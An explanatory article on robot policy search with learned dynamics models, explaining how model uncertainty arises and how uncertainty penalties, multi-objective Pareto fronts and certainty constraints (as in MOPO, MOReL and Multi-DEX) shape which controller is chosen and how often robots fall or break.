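# Uncertainty penalties and certainty constraints in robot policy search

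## How robots learn from predictive models, and how overconfident predictions cause damage

Policy search is a family of methods for improving a robot's behaviour through practice. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses, such as joint angles, speeds and tilt, into motor commands. Engineers write it as a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A hand-made controller may have four parameters, while a neural network may have thousands. A reward function scores every moment of an attempt, for instance by how closely the robot matches a commanded speed, and the sum of those scores is the *return*. Policy search looks for the θ that gives the highest average return.

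Trying many settings on the robot and keeping the best is rarely practical, as Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018) explain in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*. One grasping project needed about 800,000 grasps, which 6 to 14 robot arms collected over two months. Even a policy with only four parameters, for getting hold of a ball, took 672 trials to tune. Physical trials can't run faster than real time, and someone has to pick up the robot when it falls over.

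Practice also wears robots out. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a legged robot that gradually wore holes in its feet while learning. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) cites a team at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots meant to work where humans cannot safely go. The team's Atlas robot had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days".

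### Practising inside a model

In model-based policy search, most of the robot's practice is simulated on a computer. The simulation uses a *dynamics model*, a learned function that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action.

1. The robot moves at random for a few seconds, and a computer logs each state, each action and the state that followed.
2. A learning algorithm fits the dynamics model to everything in the log.
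3. An optimiser looks for the θ with the highest *predicted return*. To score a candidate, it feeds the policy's first action into the model, takes the predicted state as the new starting point, and repeats this until the imagined attempt ends.
4. The robot runs the winning policy, the new data go into the log, and the loop returns to step 2.

Only the first and last steps use the hardware, which can greatly reduce the robot time needed. Much of this field descends from PILCO, an algorithm from 2011. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes it in full. On a physical cart-pole, a pole hinged to a motorised cart, PILCO learned to swing the pole up and balance it after 17.5 seconds of motion. A $370 arm learned to stack foam blocks in 230 seconds.

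PILCO uses calculus to decide which way to adjust θ, which limits the reward functions and policies it can handle. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues, 2017) introduced Black-DROPS, an algorithm without this restriction. Its optimiser samples candidate policies, ranks them by how well they do in imagined attempts, and then samples new candidates closer to the best ones. Black-DROPS needed about as little robot time as PILCO and also learned to control a physical arm with four joints.

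### Where the uncertainty figure comes from

Both algorithms use a *Gaussian process* as the dynamics model. A Gaussian process predicts by similarity: it compares a new state and action, x, with every logged one and combines the changes that followed those, weighted by resemblance. Its prediction has a mean and a variance:

mean(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y holds the logged changes, k holds the similarity of x to each logged point, K holds the similarities among the logged points, and σ² is the noise in the data. Near the data, the subtracted term is large, so the variance is small. Far from the data, every entry of k approaches zero and the variance returns to k(x, x), its value before any data were logged. The second formula does not contain y, so the logged changes affect the variance only through a few scale settings fitted to them. Otherwise the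 variance reflects where the robot has been, and a prediction that turned out badly does not directly raise it.

Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much this variance matters by keeping only the mean. In the simulated cart-pole task, average learning success fell from 94.52% to 0%. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) attributes this kind of failure to *model bias*, in which many different models fit a small data set but the method picks one and treats it as certain. The drop measures failure to learn, not physical damage. Without the variance, the predicted trajectories were essentially arbitrary and never came near the target, so the optimiser had no direction for improvement.

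PILCO favours uncertain states early in learning and avoids them later, because it averages the cost over the whole spread of predicted states. Its cost function is nearly flat far from the target, so a wide spread there lowers the expected cost because part of it reaches the target, while a wide spread close to the target raises it. An engineer who wants caution from the first trial has to add it to the algorithm.

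Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets and struggle with abrupt changes, such as a foot striking the ground. Most recent work instead uses the kind of neural network *ensemble* that *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made popular. Chua and colleagues trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the log, to output a mean and a variance for the next state.

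If all five networks predict a forward speed close to 0.5 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, they agree, and the remaining spread comes from the system itself, for example from uneven ground or sensor noise. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains however much data the robot collects. If the five means instead run from −0.3 to 0.9 m/s for some unfamiliar action, the logged data are not enough to determine what will happen. The disagreement measures *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data can remove. In an ensemble, the average of the five variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the five means estimates the epistemic part. In a Gaussian process, σ² is the aleatoric part, and the variance formula above gives the epistemic part.

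The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. A slippery floor stays risky however long the robot practises on it, while an untried movement may become routine after one attempt. The variance that a single network predicts can't measure both kinds. Chua and colleagues point out that it takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, where a warning would be useful.

*Bayesian optimisation* learns a direct map from the policy parameters θ to the return, without modelling the dynamics, so its uncertainty is about how well an untried setting will score. The survey by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describes a cautious variant, SafeOpt, which starts from a controller known to be safe and tries only settings that it estimates to be safe. SafeOpt improved a quadrotor's controller this way. But a dynamics model gives an uncertainty estimate for every simulated step, whereas a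 score summarises a whole attempt, so uncertainty about the score does not show when, or in which posture, the robot would enter unfamiliar states.

### How the search exploits mistakes

An optimiser that compares thousands of policies inside a model tends to pick those whose performance the model overestimates. This is called *model exploitation*, and Singh (2026) gives a clear example in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. The robot, ANYmal D, has four legs and twelve motorised joints. Singh rebuilt a published neural-network model of it three times, using recordings of the robot walking, and trained a policy inside each rebuilt model. Each model was a single network, so the search could not penalise policies for disagreement between networks.

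The three policies had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the model that the original developers had released. Singh then ran the policies in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator used in place of the robot. All three fell in every one of 80 episodes, while the policy with the lowest predicted return fell in 10%. In the rebuilt models, at most 0.2% of predicted episodes had ended in a fall.

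The recordings explain much of this. None of their 10,000 rows shows a fall, so the network that predicts falls had no example to learn from. The failed policies' imagined states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' own policy. No hardware was at risk in this study, but a robot running those policies would have fallen every time.

How general is the problem? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking, in which the model rates policy A above policy B while reality rates B above A. The paper proves that on large sets of policies such a pair is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, which a robot is not, and the existence of a reversed pair does not mean that a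 given search will land on it. Still, it gives little hope that a somewhat better model will make the problem vanish. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, work with the size of the disappointment instead:

real return ≥ predicted return − C

The gap C grows with the number of imagined steps and with the model's worst error in the region where the policy uses it. A designer can therefore shrink C by keeping imagined attempts short or within regions where the model is accurate.

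The number of steps matters because errors compound. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so from the second step on the model starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. If ε is the largest error in one step and L is the largest factor by which the model can multiply the distance between two states, the error may reach ε + Lε after two steps and ε(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) after H steps. For L above 1, this grows roughly as εLᴴ/(L − 1), the form given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With L = 1.05, the bound after 100 steps is about 2,600 times the one-step error, while with L = 0.9 it never exceeds ten times that error. These are worst cases, but they are consistent with experiments on simulated and real data. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found that the robot's own dynamics determine how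 fast the error grows more than the choice of model or data does.

One-step tests can hide these problems. In Singh's audit, a model trained to predict a single step was more accurate than the comparison model at one step, but its error was 2.6 times as large two seconds ahead, the span used to train the policies. Estimated uncertainty can also grow more slowly than the actual error. PILCO treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step, which partly cancels out. A model that is wrong in the same direction at every step drifts further than this calculation allows for, and Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore underestimate its uncertainty.

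### Building the uncertainty into the search

An *uncertainty penalty* subtracts the model's uncertainty u from the reward r, so that the search maximises r − λu, where the weight λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts against reward. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses this form for ANYmal D, with the disagreement among five networks as u. An *uncertainty objective* treats minimising u as a separate goal alongside maximising the return, which gives an engineer a range of trade-offs to choose from. A *certainty constraint* excludes any policy, state or action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold κ, however high its predicted reward. Frauenknecht and colleagues apply one to imagined attempts, ending each when it leaves the region where the model is certain enough.

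A *safety constraint* limits something physical, such as the torque on a joint or contact with an obstacle. It is easy to confuse with a certainty constraint, but a policy can satisfy either one while violating the other. If a robot has fallen off the same step fifty times, its model has plenty of data about that step and will predict the next fall with great confidence, so a certainty constraint allows the policy. The same constraint may forbid a light arm from moving slowly through empty air it has never visited, because the model is highly uncertain there, even though the movement is harmless. Uncertainty is only indirectly related to damage, because it marks where the model's predictions of danger may be wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a safety filter that takes two inputs, a definition of failure and a map of where the model is uncertain, and steers the robot away from both.

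### What counts as damage

Few studies report broken parts. *ROBEL* (2019), which introduced a set of low-cost robots for learning experiments, is an exception. One site logged 9,000 hours of training and 19 broken motors, another 5,000 hours and 10, or roughly one motor every 500 hours. Most researchers count something easier, a *damage proxy*. From closest to real harm to furthest from it, the common ones run roughly like this:

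1. Peak loads on the body: contact force, joint torque, the force passing through a joint, and the speed with which a joint hits its end stop. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls contact force the direct metric of hardware damage in a fall. Researchers often take these figures from simulation, as *SafeFall* (2025) does.
2. Falls and collisions.
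3. Violations of a limit on position, speed or torque. Engineers usually set such limits with a margin, so crossing one may do no harm.
4. Human interventions. A person may step in to prevent a crash, or only to put an object back within reach.
5. Joint travel, the total distance the joints have turned, as a stand-in for slow wear. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) uses it while conceding that nobody has yet related it to motor current or temperature.
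6. Low return on the robot, which may mean a crash or merely a slow walk.

The damage from a fall depends heavily on the robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), one or two hard falls left an unprotected humanoid with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and broken actuators, while the same model in soft protectors fell more than thirty times without visible damage. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls of a smaller, lighter robot and only two hardware failures, which it attributes to loose screws and glue. Avoiding ten falls could therefore prevent ten repairs on one robot and none on another.

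Small counts are also unreliable. In *Practice Is Not Free*, five of the six interventions under one test condition came from a single session. A robot can also bring most of these numbers to zero by not moving. In Singh's audit, two models badly degraded by compression produced policies that never fell because they stood still and ignored every command. These policies ranked third and fourth of nine by the training code's reward.

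## How a penalty, an objective and a constraint change which policy is chosen

Let J be a policy's predicted return and u its uncertainty, here the model's uncertainty added up over all the steps of an imagined attempt. The three ways of building u into the search give the optimiser three different problems:

- uncertainty penalty: maximise J − λu
- uncertainty objective: find the Pareto front of J and −u
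- certainty constraint: maximise J subject to u ≤ κ

A policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both return and uncertainty and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so moving along it always means giving up some return for less uncertainty, or the reverse.

The weight λ is the amount of predicted return needed to offset one unit of uncertainty. At λ = 5, a policy with one more unit of uncertainty than another is preferred if its predicted return is more than five units higher. The threshold κ excludes any policy whose uncertainty exceeds it, however high the predicted return, and uncertainty below κ does not affect which policy is chosen.

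### Three policies

Suppose the search for a walking robot's controller turns up three policies, with these invented numbers:

| Policy | Predicted return J | Uncertainty u | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a slow shuffle | 40 | 1 | 38 |
| B, a brisk walk | 55 | 3 | 50 |
| C, a run | 100 | 6 | −20 |

The model is nearly right about A and B. C exploits a mistake in the model and makes the real robot fall. A search that ignores u picks C, although B is the best of the three.

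With a penalty, the scores are 40 − λ for A, 55 − 3λ for B and 100 − 6λ for C. C scores highest until λ = 12, where it ties with A at 28, and A scores highest beyond that. B never scores highest, because it beats A only when λ is below 7.5 and beats C only when λ is above 15. An engineer who gradually raises λ therefore switches from C, which falls, directly to A, which shuffles.

With a constraint, the search chooses policy A when 1 ≤ κ < 3, B when 3 ≤ κ < 6, and C when κ ≥ 6. No policy satisfies the constraint when κ < 1.

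All three policies lie on the Pareto front, since each step up in return costs some certainty.

### When λ and κ reach the same policies

For any policy that a penalty selects, some threshold selects the same policy. Suppose a policy has the highest penalised score at some λ, and κ equals that policy's uncertainty. Another policy with a higher return and no more uncertainty would have had a higher penalised score, so the constraint still selects the original policy.

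Whether a penalty can select the same policy as a constraint depends on the shape of the front. With uncertainty on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, maximising J − λu amounts to lowering a line of slope λ from above until it touches a point. The straight line from A to C passes through 64 at u = 3, and B lies below it at 55, so a descending line always touches A or C first. If B's predicted return were 70, B would lie above the line from A to C, and any λ between 10 and 15 would select it. When the front bulges outward everywhere, every κ has a matching λ, which is the slope of the front at κ. This slope is the rate at which predicted return rises as the permitted uncertainty increases.

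Mathematicians call a point like B *unsupported*. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing tasks for drones, proves that no choice of weights reaches such points. In path planning, a weighted sum may therefore miss a path that meets all the limits, as *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) describes.

Allowing random policies removes the dents in the front. For example, the robot could choose at random before each attempt, running A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Its average uncertainty would be 3 and its average predicted return 64, which beats B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums reach the whole front once policies may act at random. This does little to protect a robot, because the mixture satisfies u ≤ 4 on average but has an average real return of 14.8 and falls in two attempts out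 of five. A threshold meant to prevent falls has to apply to each attempt rather than to the average over many.

A penalty and a constraint can have the same optimal value but lead to different policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a constrained problem and its best-tuned penalty have the same optimal value, provided that policies may be random and at least one is strictly within the limit. In the example with κ = 3, the matching weight is λ = 12 and the shared value is 28 + 12 × 3 = 64, the predicted return of the mixture. But at λ = 12, A, C and every mixture of the two tie at 28, so the optimiser may return any of them, including pure C, whose uncertainty of 6 exceeds the limit of 3.

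*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which no fixed weights work. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in the space between them. If one region carries more weight, the robot neglects the other. If the weights are equal, a policy that ignores one region can score as well as a policy that visits both. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot runs, raising the weight of whichever requirement is falling short, so that the requirements hold in the long run. The same method could satisfy a limit on uncertainty by alternating between A and C, but a fragile robot would not survive that for long.

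### Choosing from the front

An uncertainty objective produces a set of policies, but the robot can run only one at a time, so a final rule has to choose among them. If that rule takes the policy on the front with the highest predicted return, it picks C. The policy with the highest J is always on the front (in a tie, the least uncertain one is), so the extra objective doesn't change what the robot does. Multi-DEX, the algorithm that Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018) introduced in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, uses this rule but occasionally picks a random policy from the front instead. With only A, B and C available, the random choice would also be C one time in three.

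Choosing the best trade-off along the front does no better, because moving from A to B gains 7.5 units of return per unit of uncertainty, while moving from B to C gains 15. An uncertainty objective protects the robot only if the final selection uses it, for instance by discarding every policy with u above 4 and then taking the highest return left. The front's advantages are that it includes B and that the engineer can set the threshold after seeing how much return is lost at each level of caution. It also avoids a problem with weighted sums, where changing the units of u changes what a given λ means.

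*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether a pool of policies spread along the front improves performance. Its method, HiP3, trains such a pool from logged data, keeps the most promising few, and switches between them while learning a new task. A comparison version trained its five policies with five fixed weightings of return against certainty. On four simulated tasks, HiP3 averaged 82.1 and the weighted version 62.6, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The two pools also differed in how their policies were trained, so dents in the front may not explain the whole gap.

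HiP3 chooses its finalists by running the candidates on the new task and ranking the results. In the example, this would immediately reveal the problem with C, but C would have to be run first. A variant that estimated each candidate's value without running it scored 78.4, so in simulation the safer ranking lowered the score only slightly.

### When the uncertainty itself is wrong

So far the model has overestimated C's return, but its uncertainty estimates have been accurate. Now suppose every u is a third of its correct value, so that A, B and C have uncertainties of 1/3, 1 and 2. With λ = 12, the scores become 36, 43 and 76, and C wins. With κ = 4, all three policies pass, and C wins again. Once someone notices the error, tripling λ or dividing κ by three restores every choice, because the ratios between the uncertainties have not changed.

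Suppose instead that the model is right about A and B but gives C an uncertainty of 1.5. C now has a higher predicted return and a lower uncertainty than B, so it dominates B. B is no longer on the front, and no value of λ or κ selects it. With λ = 12, the scores for A, B and C are 28, 19 and 82, so the penalty selects C. With κ = 4, every policy passes, and the constraint also selects C. The engineer can keep C off the robot only by raising λ above 120 or lowering κ below 1.5, and either change selects A.

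A search is more likely than random sampling to find a policy whose uncertainty u is underestimated. The optimiser looks for high values of J − λu, which can occur where u is too low as well as where J is too high, so model exploitation extends to the uncertainty estimate. That estimate may be accurate on average over the logged data and still be wrong for the policy the search selects.

### From model error to lost return

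The argument for subtracting uncertainty relies on a bound on how far the real return can fall below the predicted one. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapts this bound from earlier work. It discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

1. Imagine an attempt that follows the model for the first j steps and the real robot from then on. Call its expected return Wⱼ. W₀ is the real return, and as j grows, Wⱼ approaches the predicted return.
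2. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition. Both follow the model before it and the robot after it. The difference between them is therefore γʲ⁺¹ times the difference between two real values, one for the next state that the model predicts and one for the next state that the robot would reach. A state's *real value* is what the policy would earn on the robot from there.
3. Adding up these differences over all j cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves the predicted return minus the real return.
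4. No single difference can exceed c × d. Here d measures how far the model's prediction for that state and action is from the truth, and c measures how strongly the real value can depend on the next state.

Together these give

real return ≥ predicted return − γc × (expected sum of γᵗd over the imagined attempt)

The inequality from Frauenknecht and colleagues uses the worst error within a region, while this one uses the error along the path the policy takes in the model, so errors in places the policy never visits there don't count. Because the path is imagined, a computer could calculate the sum without moving the robot if it knew d.

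The constant c can be hard to verify or very large, depending on how d is measured. If d is the distance between the predicted and actual next states, c is the steepest rate at which real value changes with the state. For a walking robot that rate can be enormous, since a few degrees of tilt may turn a stride into a fall. Yu and colleagues note that an engineer generally can't verify such a rate. They prefer to measure d as the difference between two probability distributions, which requires only that rewards stay below some maximum. Then c is the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, or 100 for a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, which makes the bound easier to justify but much looser.

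### MOPO and its penalty theorem

Nobody knows d, because that would require the true dynamics. MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, puts the model's uncertainty u in its place. *Offline* means that the algorithm learns from a fixed log and collects no new data. The theory rests on one premise:

u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) for every state s and action a

If this holds and λ = γc, then J − λu is a lower bound on the real return of every policy. In the example, C's predicted return is 120 too high and its uncertainty is 6, so λ must be at least 20 for the bound to hold for C. At λ = 12, C's penalised score of 28 is not a lower bound, because its real return is −20.

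Yu and colleagues then prove that the policy MOPO selects satisfies

real return of the selected policy ≥ the maximum, over all policies π, of [real return of π − 2λu(π)]

The selected policy's real return is at least its own penalised score, which is at least any rival's penalised score. The rival's predicted return is at most λu below its real return, and the penalty subtracts another λu. The selected policy's real return is therefore at most 2λu below the rival's, which proves the bound.

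At λ = 20, the floors for A, B and C are 20, −5 and −20, so MOPO selects A. The theorem guarantees a real return of at least 38 − 2 × 20 × 1 = −2, which is true but weak, since A earns 38. The theorem also connects the penalty to a constraint, because for any limit δ, the selected policy earns at most 2λδ less than the best policy with u ≤ δ. For δ = 3, that best policy is B, and the guaranteed return is 50 − 120 = −70. A shuffling policy easily meets that, so the theorem does not ensure that MOPO will select the brisk walk.

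In practice MOPO doesn't meet the premise. Its u is the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues state that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Chua and colleagues pointed out that a network's predicted spread can take any value on inputs far from its training data. Taking the largest of several therefore helps only if at least one of them happens to be wide. The theoretical value of λ also no longer applies, and Yu and colleagues let the user choose it, larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it. Tuning λ corrects a u that is too low by the same factor for every policy, like the factor of three above, but not a u that is far too low for a single policy.

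The penalty usually improved returns. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with the algorithm it extends, which has no penalty, on 12 logs from simulated robots in D4RL, a public benchmark. MOPO's average score was higher on 11 logs, although scores on several varied widely between repeated runs. On the twelfth, from a one-legged hopper, MOPO scored 23.7 and the algorithm without the penalty scored 56.0.

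### MOReL and its halting rule

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the same time, divides all pairs of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most some small α. MOReL then alters the model so that any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which an imagined attempt can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. The search runs as usual inside this altered, pessimistic model.

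The rule combines features of a constraint and a penalty. As in a certainty constraint, a threshold sets where the model counts as reliable, but a policy that crosses it receives a fixed penalty instead of being ruled out. Because of discounting, a policy that crosses the threshold late in an attempt loses less than one that crosses early, and the search may still choose it if every other policy scores worse.

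If the negative reward equals the worst possible reward, −R, the main theorem gives

real return ≥ return in the pessimistic model − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − (a term for errors in the starting state)

This floor contains no term for unknown territory, because the pessimistic model already assumes the worst there. Errors in territory that the detector classifies as known still matter a great deal. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the middle term is 198, while returns can only range from −100 to 100, so a one per cent error at each step is enough to make the guarantee uninformative. At α = 0.0001 the term falls to about 2.

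The theorem also bounds the pessimistic return from below. Pessimism may lower a policy's estimated return by up to 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps before the policy first enters an unknown region. If the best policy enters one early, MOReL may never find it. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm limited to the same log could do much better.

This method relies on a similar premise to MOPO's, that any pair the detector marks as known really is known. The practical version trains four networks and marks a pair as unknown when the largest disagreement between any two of them exceeds a tuned threshold. If all four make the same wrong prediction, the detector marks the pair as known, and the pessimistic model does not discourage the search from going there. This is the same failure as in the example where policy C has a reported uncertainty of 1.5.

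Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same kind of search in a model without MOReL's pessimism. For three of the four simulated robots, the search without pessimism improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred rounds, as would be expected if it were exploiting the model's errors. MOReL improved steadily, and its return in the pessimistic model never rose much above its return in the simulator that stood in for reality.

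On the 12 D4RL logs, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight logs from the hopper and a two-legged walker, and MOPO scored higher on all four from the half-cheetah robot. The two algorithms also differ in their networks and in how they improve the policy, so we can't conclude from these scores that hard limits suit robots that balance on one or two legs. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state is missing from MOReL's released code, and that the size of the penalty differs considerably between the code and the paper. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the exact rule that the theorem describes.

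A later paper, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps the halt but replaces the negative reward with zero. A zero reward discourages a policy from leaving known territory only if staying there would earn positive reward. If the rewards are mostly negative, as when they penalize energy use or distance from a target, ending the attempt early raises the total reward.

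Yu and colleagues see an advantage in penalizing uncertainty rather than ending the attempt when it gets too high, because a policy can then take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. But a penalty can miss how uncertainty is spread across steps. If one policy has an uncertainty of 0.03 at each of 100 steps, and another has an uncertainty of 3 at a single step and none elsewhere, both total 3 without discounting, so a penalty subtracts the same amount from both. A limit of 1 on each step excludes only the second policy. Such a limit can help prevent damage, since a robot may fall on a single badly predicted step. However, it can miss small errors that build up over a long attempt, so Frauenknecht and colleagues add a second limit on the total uncertainty.

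### Caution against exploration

High uncertainty is also a reason to visit a state, because epistemic uncertainty marks where new data would improve the model most. Kidambi and colleagues point out that two early algorithms, E³ and R-MAX, already split states into known and unknown, but not to make the search pessimistic. R-MAX treats unknown states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which encourages the learner to explore them, whereas MOReL assigns them the lowest. Pessimism makes sense for a fixed log because no new data will arrive to correct a mistake. A robot that keeps practising can correct its model, but it has to survive collecting the data.

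In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) use a game with two slot-machine arms to show how an uncertainty penalty can make a learner miss a better option. One arm pays out half the time, and the log contains only pulls of that arm. The models in an ensemble trained on the log disagreed roughly ten times as much about the untried arm as about the familiar one. With a large enough λ, the learner always pulls the familiar arm, even if the other pays every time. Ni and colleagues also trained a learner without a penalty on many versions of the game that all fit the log, and gave it a memory of its own results. It tried the untried arm briefly, then kept to whichever arm was better. It gained much more when the untried arm was better than it lost when that arm was worse.

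A bad pull in this game loses one payout, but a bad attempt can break a robot's gearbox. If the robot in the worked example has 100 attempts left and C performs as predicted, switching to C earns 100 per attempt instead of 50, a gain of 5,000. If C fails, the robot earns −20 once instead of 50, a loss of 70, and goes back to B. Trying C therefore increases the return on average if its chance of working is above about 1.4%. On return alone, exploring is nearly always the better choice. If failure also brings a repair bill worth 5,000 units, the same as 100 good attempts with B, the required chance rises to about 50%. The case for caution depends heavily on costs that most reward functions leave out.

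In HiP3's simulated tests, the policy with the highest predicted return learned best when gravity, friction and rewards had changed since the log was recorded, while the policy with the lowest uncertainty did best when the task stayed the same. The same reversal appeared in four further comparisons. These results measure return after practice, not how often each policy fell during that practice.

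A certainty constraint can also stop the robot from collecting the data that would make an excluded policy less uncertain. With κ = 4, the robot runs B repeatedly and logs mostly states near B. Unless B and C share some states, the uncertainty of C stays close to 6 and the threshold excludes C indefinitely. Excluding C is right for C as described, but the threshold would also exclude C if it really earned 100. To improve, the robot has to try policies slightly beyond B, whose uncertainty falls as data accumulate nearby. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe this kind of gradual expansion, in which the permitted region grows as the model improves.

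The three forms differ in how well they can combine caution with exploration. Adding an exploration bonus βu to a penalised score gives J + βu − λu, or J − (λ − β)u. This leaves a single coefficient on u, so the search either avoids uncertainty everywhere or seeks it everywhere. A constraint keeps the bonus and the limit separate. Maximising J + βu subject to u ≤ κ sends the robot towards the most informative behaviour within the limit, which is B when κ = 4. Separate objectives also keep exploration and caution distinct. Multi-DEX has one objective for novel movements and another for low model uncertainty, though its final selection still determines which of them the robot follows.

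## Simulation studies of uncertainty as an objective or a penalty

Kaushik and colleagues designed Multi-DEX for tasks in which a robot receives no reward until it has almost succeeded. An arm learning to open a drawer, for example, scores zero for every movement that misses the handle. PILCO and Black-DROPS search only for the highest predicted return, so if their first random trials receive no reward, they can't start learning until the arm opens the drawer by luck. Multi-DEX also searches for movements unlike any the robot has tried. Its model tends to predict those movements worst, so a third objective favours low uncertainty.

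### The three objectives of Multi-DEX

The dynamics model is a Gaussian process. To score a policy with parameters θ, Multi-DEX feeds the model's mean prediction back into the model for T steps, which gives a single imagined attempt with states x₀, x₁, …, x_T and actions a₀, a₁, and so on. It then calculates three quantities and tries to maximise all of them:

- return: J_r(θ) = Σ r(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ)
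- novelty: J_n(θ) = the smallest value of ‖β(θ) − b‖² over all b in B
- certainty: J_σ(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ‖σ(xₜ)‖²

Here β(θ) is a list of ten equally spaced states from the imagined attempt, B holds the same kind of list for policies the robot has already run, and σ(xₜ) is the model's standard deviation at step t.

The return uses only the mean prediction, whereas PILCO averages over the whole predicted distribution. A policy can therefore have a high J_r along a path where the model's predictions are highly uncertain, and only J_σ counts against that policy. J_σ also underestimates the uncertainty, because each variance covers one step from a state treated as exact and so omits how errors compound.

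A policy can score well on both novelty and certainty, because the novelty score depends mostly on the order in which the arm visits its states, and a new sequence can be made of familiar postures. But rewarding novelty gives the search another way to exploit the model, which may predict a movement that the real arm can't make. If B held the movements the arm actually made, the impossible one would still count as new after every failed attempt, and the search would keep proposing it. Kaushik and colleagues therefore store in B the trajectories that the model predicts for past policies.

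To find the Pareto front, Multi-DEX uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm. In the arm tasks it worked like this:

1. Start with 200 policies, and create 200 more by mixing and randomly altering their parameters.
2. Sort all 400 into layers. The first layer contains the policies that no other policy dominates, the second contains those that only the first layer dominates, and so on.
3. Keep the best 200. If a layer fits only in part, prefer policies in thinly populated regions of the trade-off.
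4. Repeat for 600 rounds and take the first layer as the front.

With probability 1 − ε, the robot then runs the policy on the front that has the highest predicted return. Low variance can affect this choice only when two policies have exactly the same predicted return, and the less uncertain policy then dominates the other only if it is at least as novel.

Exact ties in predicted reward are common early in tasks like these, because the model may predict zero for every policy until the arm finds a reward. The Pareto front then consists of trade-offs between novelty and certainty. Kaushik and colleagues write that Multi-DEX picks the more novel and less uncertain of two tied policies, but this rule doesn't cover the case where one is more novel and the other more certain.

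With probability ε, the robot runs a policy drawn at random from the Pareto front. The certainty objective has the most influence on this step because it adds low-uncertainty policies that would not otherwise be on the front. But except for exact ties, a policy that no other policy dominates on return and novelty stays on the front however uncertain it is. The added policies only make it less likely to be drawn.

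### What the arm experiments tested

The two main experiments used a simulated two-joint arm, four-second trials, and 20 repetitions per method. In the first, the arm had to pass through one region before reaching a goal, and ε was 0.3. Multi-DEX found good policies in fewer than 100 trials, or about 7 minutes of motion. Black-DROPS still had a median reward of almost zero after its full 250 trials. Four methods that learn without a dynamics model had 2,500 trials each, and none came close to Multi-DEX's results, although two of them (VIME and GEP-PG) have their own exploration strategies.

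In the second task, with ε = 0.4, the arm had to open a drawer and return to an upright position. Opening the drawer earns a reward by itself, so a greedy learner can get stuck there, as Black-DROPS did. Multi-DEX completed the task in about 200 trials, or 14 minutes, but needed about 1,000 trials with a four-joint arm.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the certainty objective, because neither the paper nor its supplement includes a run without it. The comparison with Black-DROPS doesn't isolate the objective's effect, since Multi-DEX also adds novelty, random choices from the front, and a memory that balances rewarded against unrewarded attempts. The memory is important in the first task, where at most one data point per attempt shows the arm passing through the first region. A Gaussian process fitted to all the data would probably treat that point as noise.

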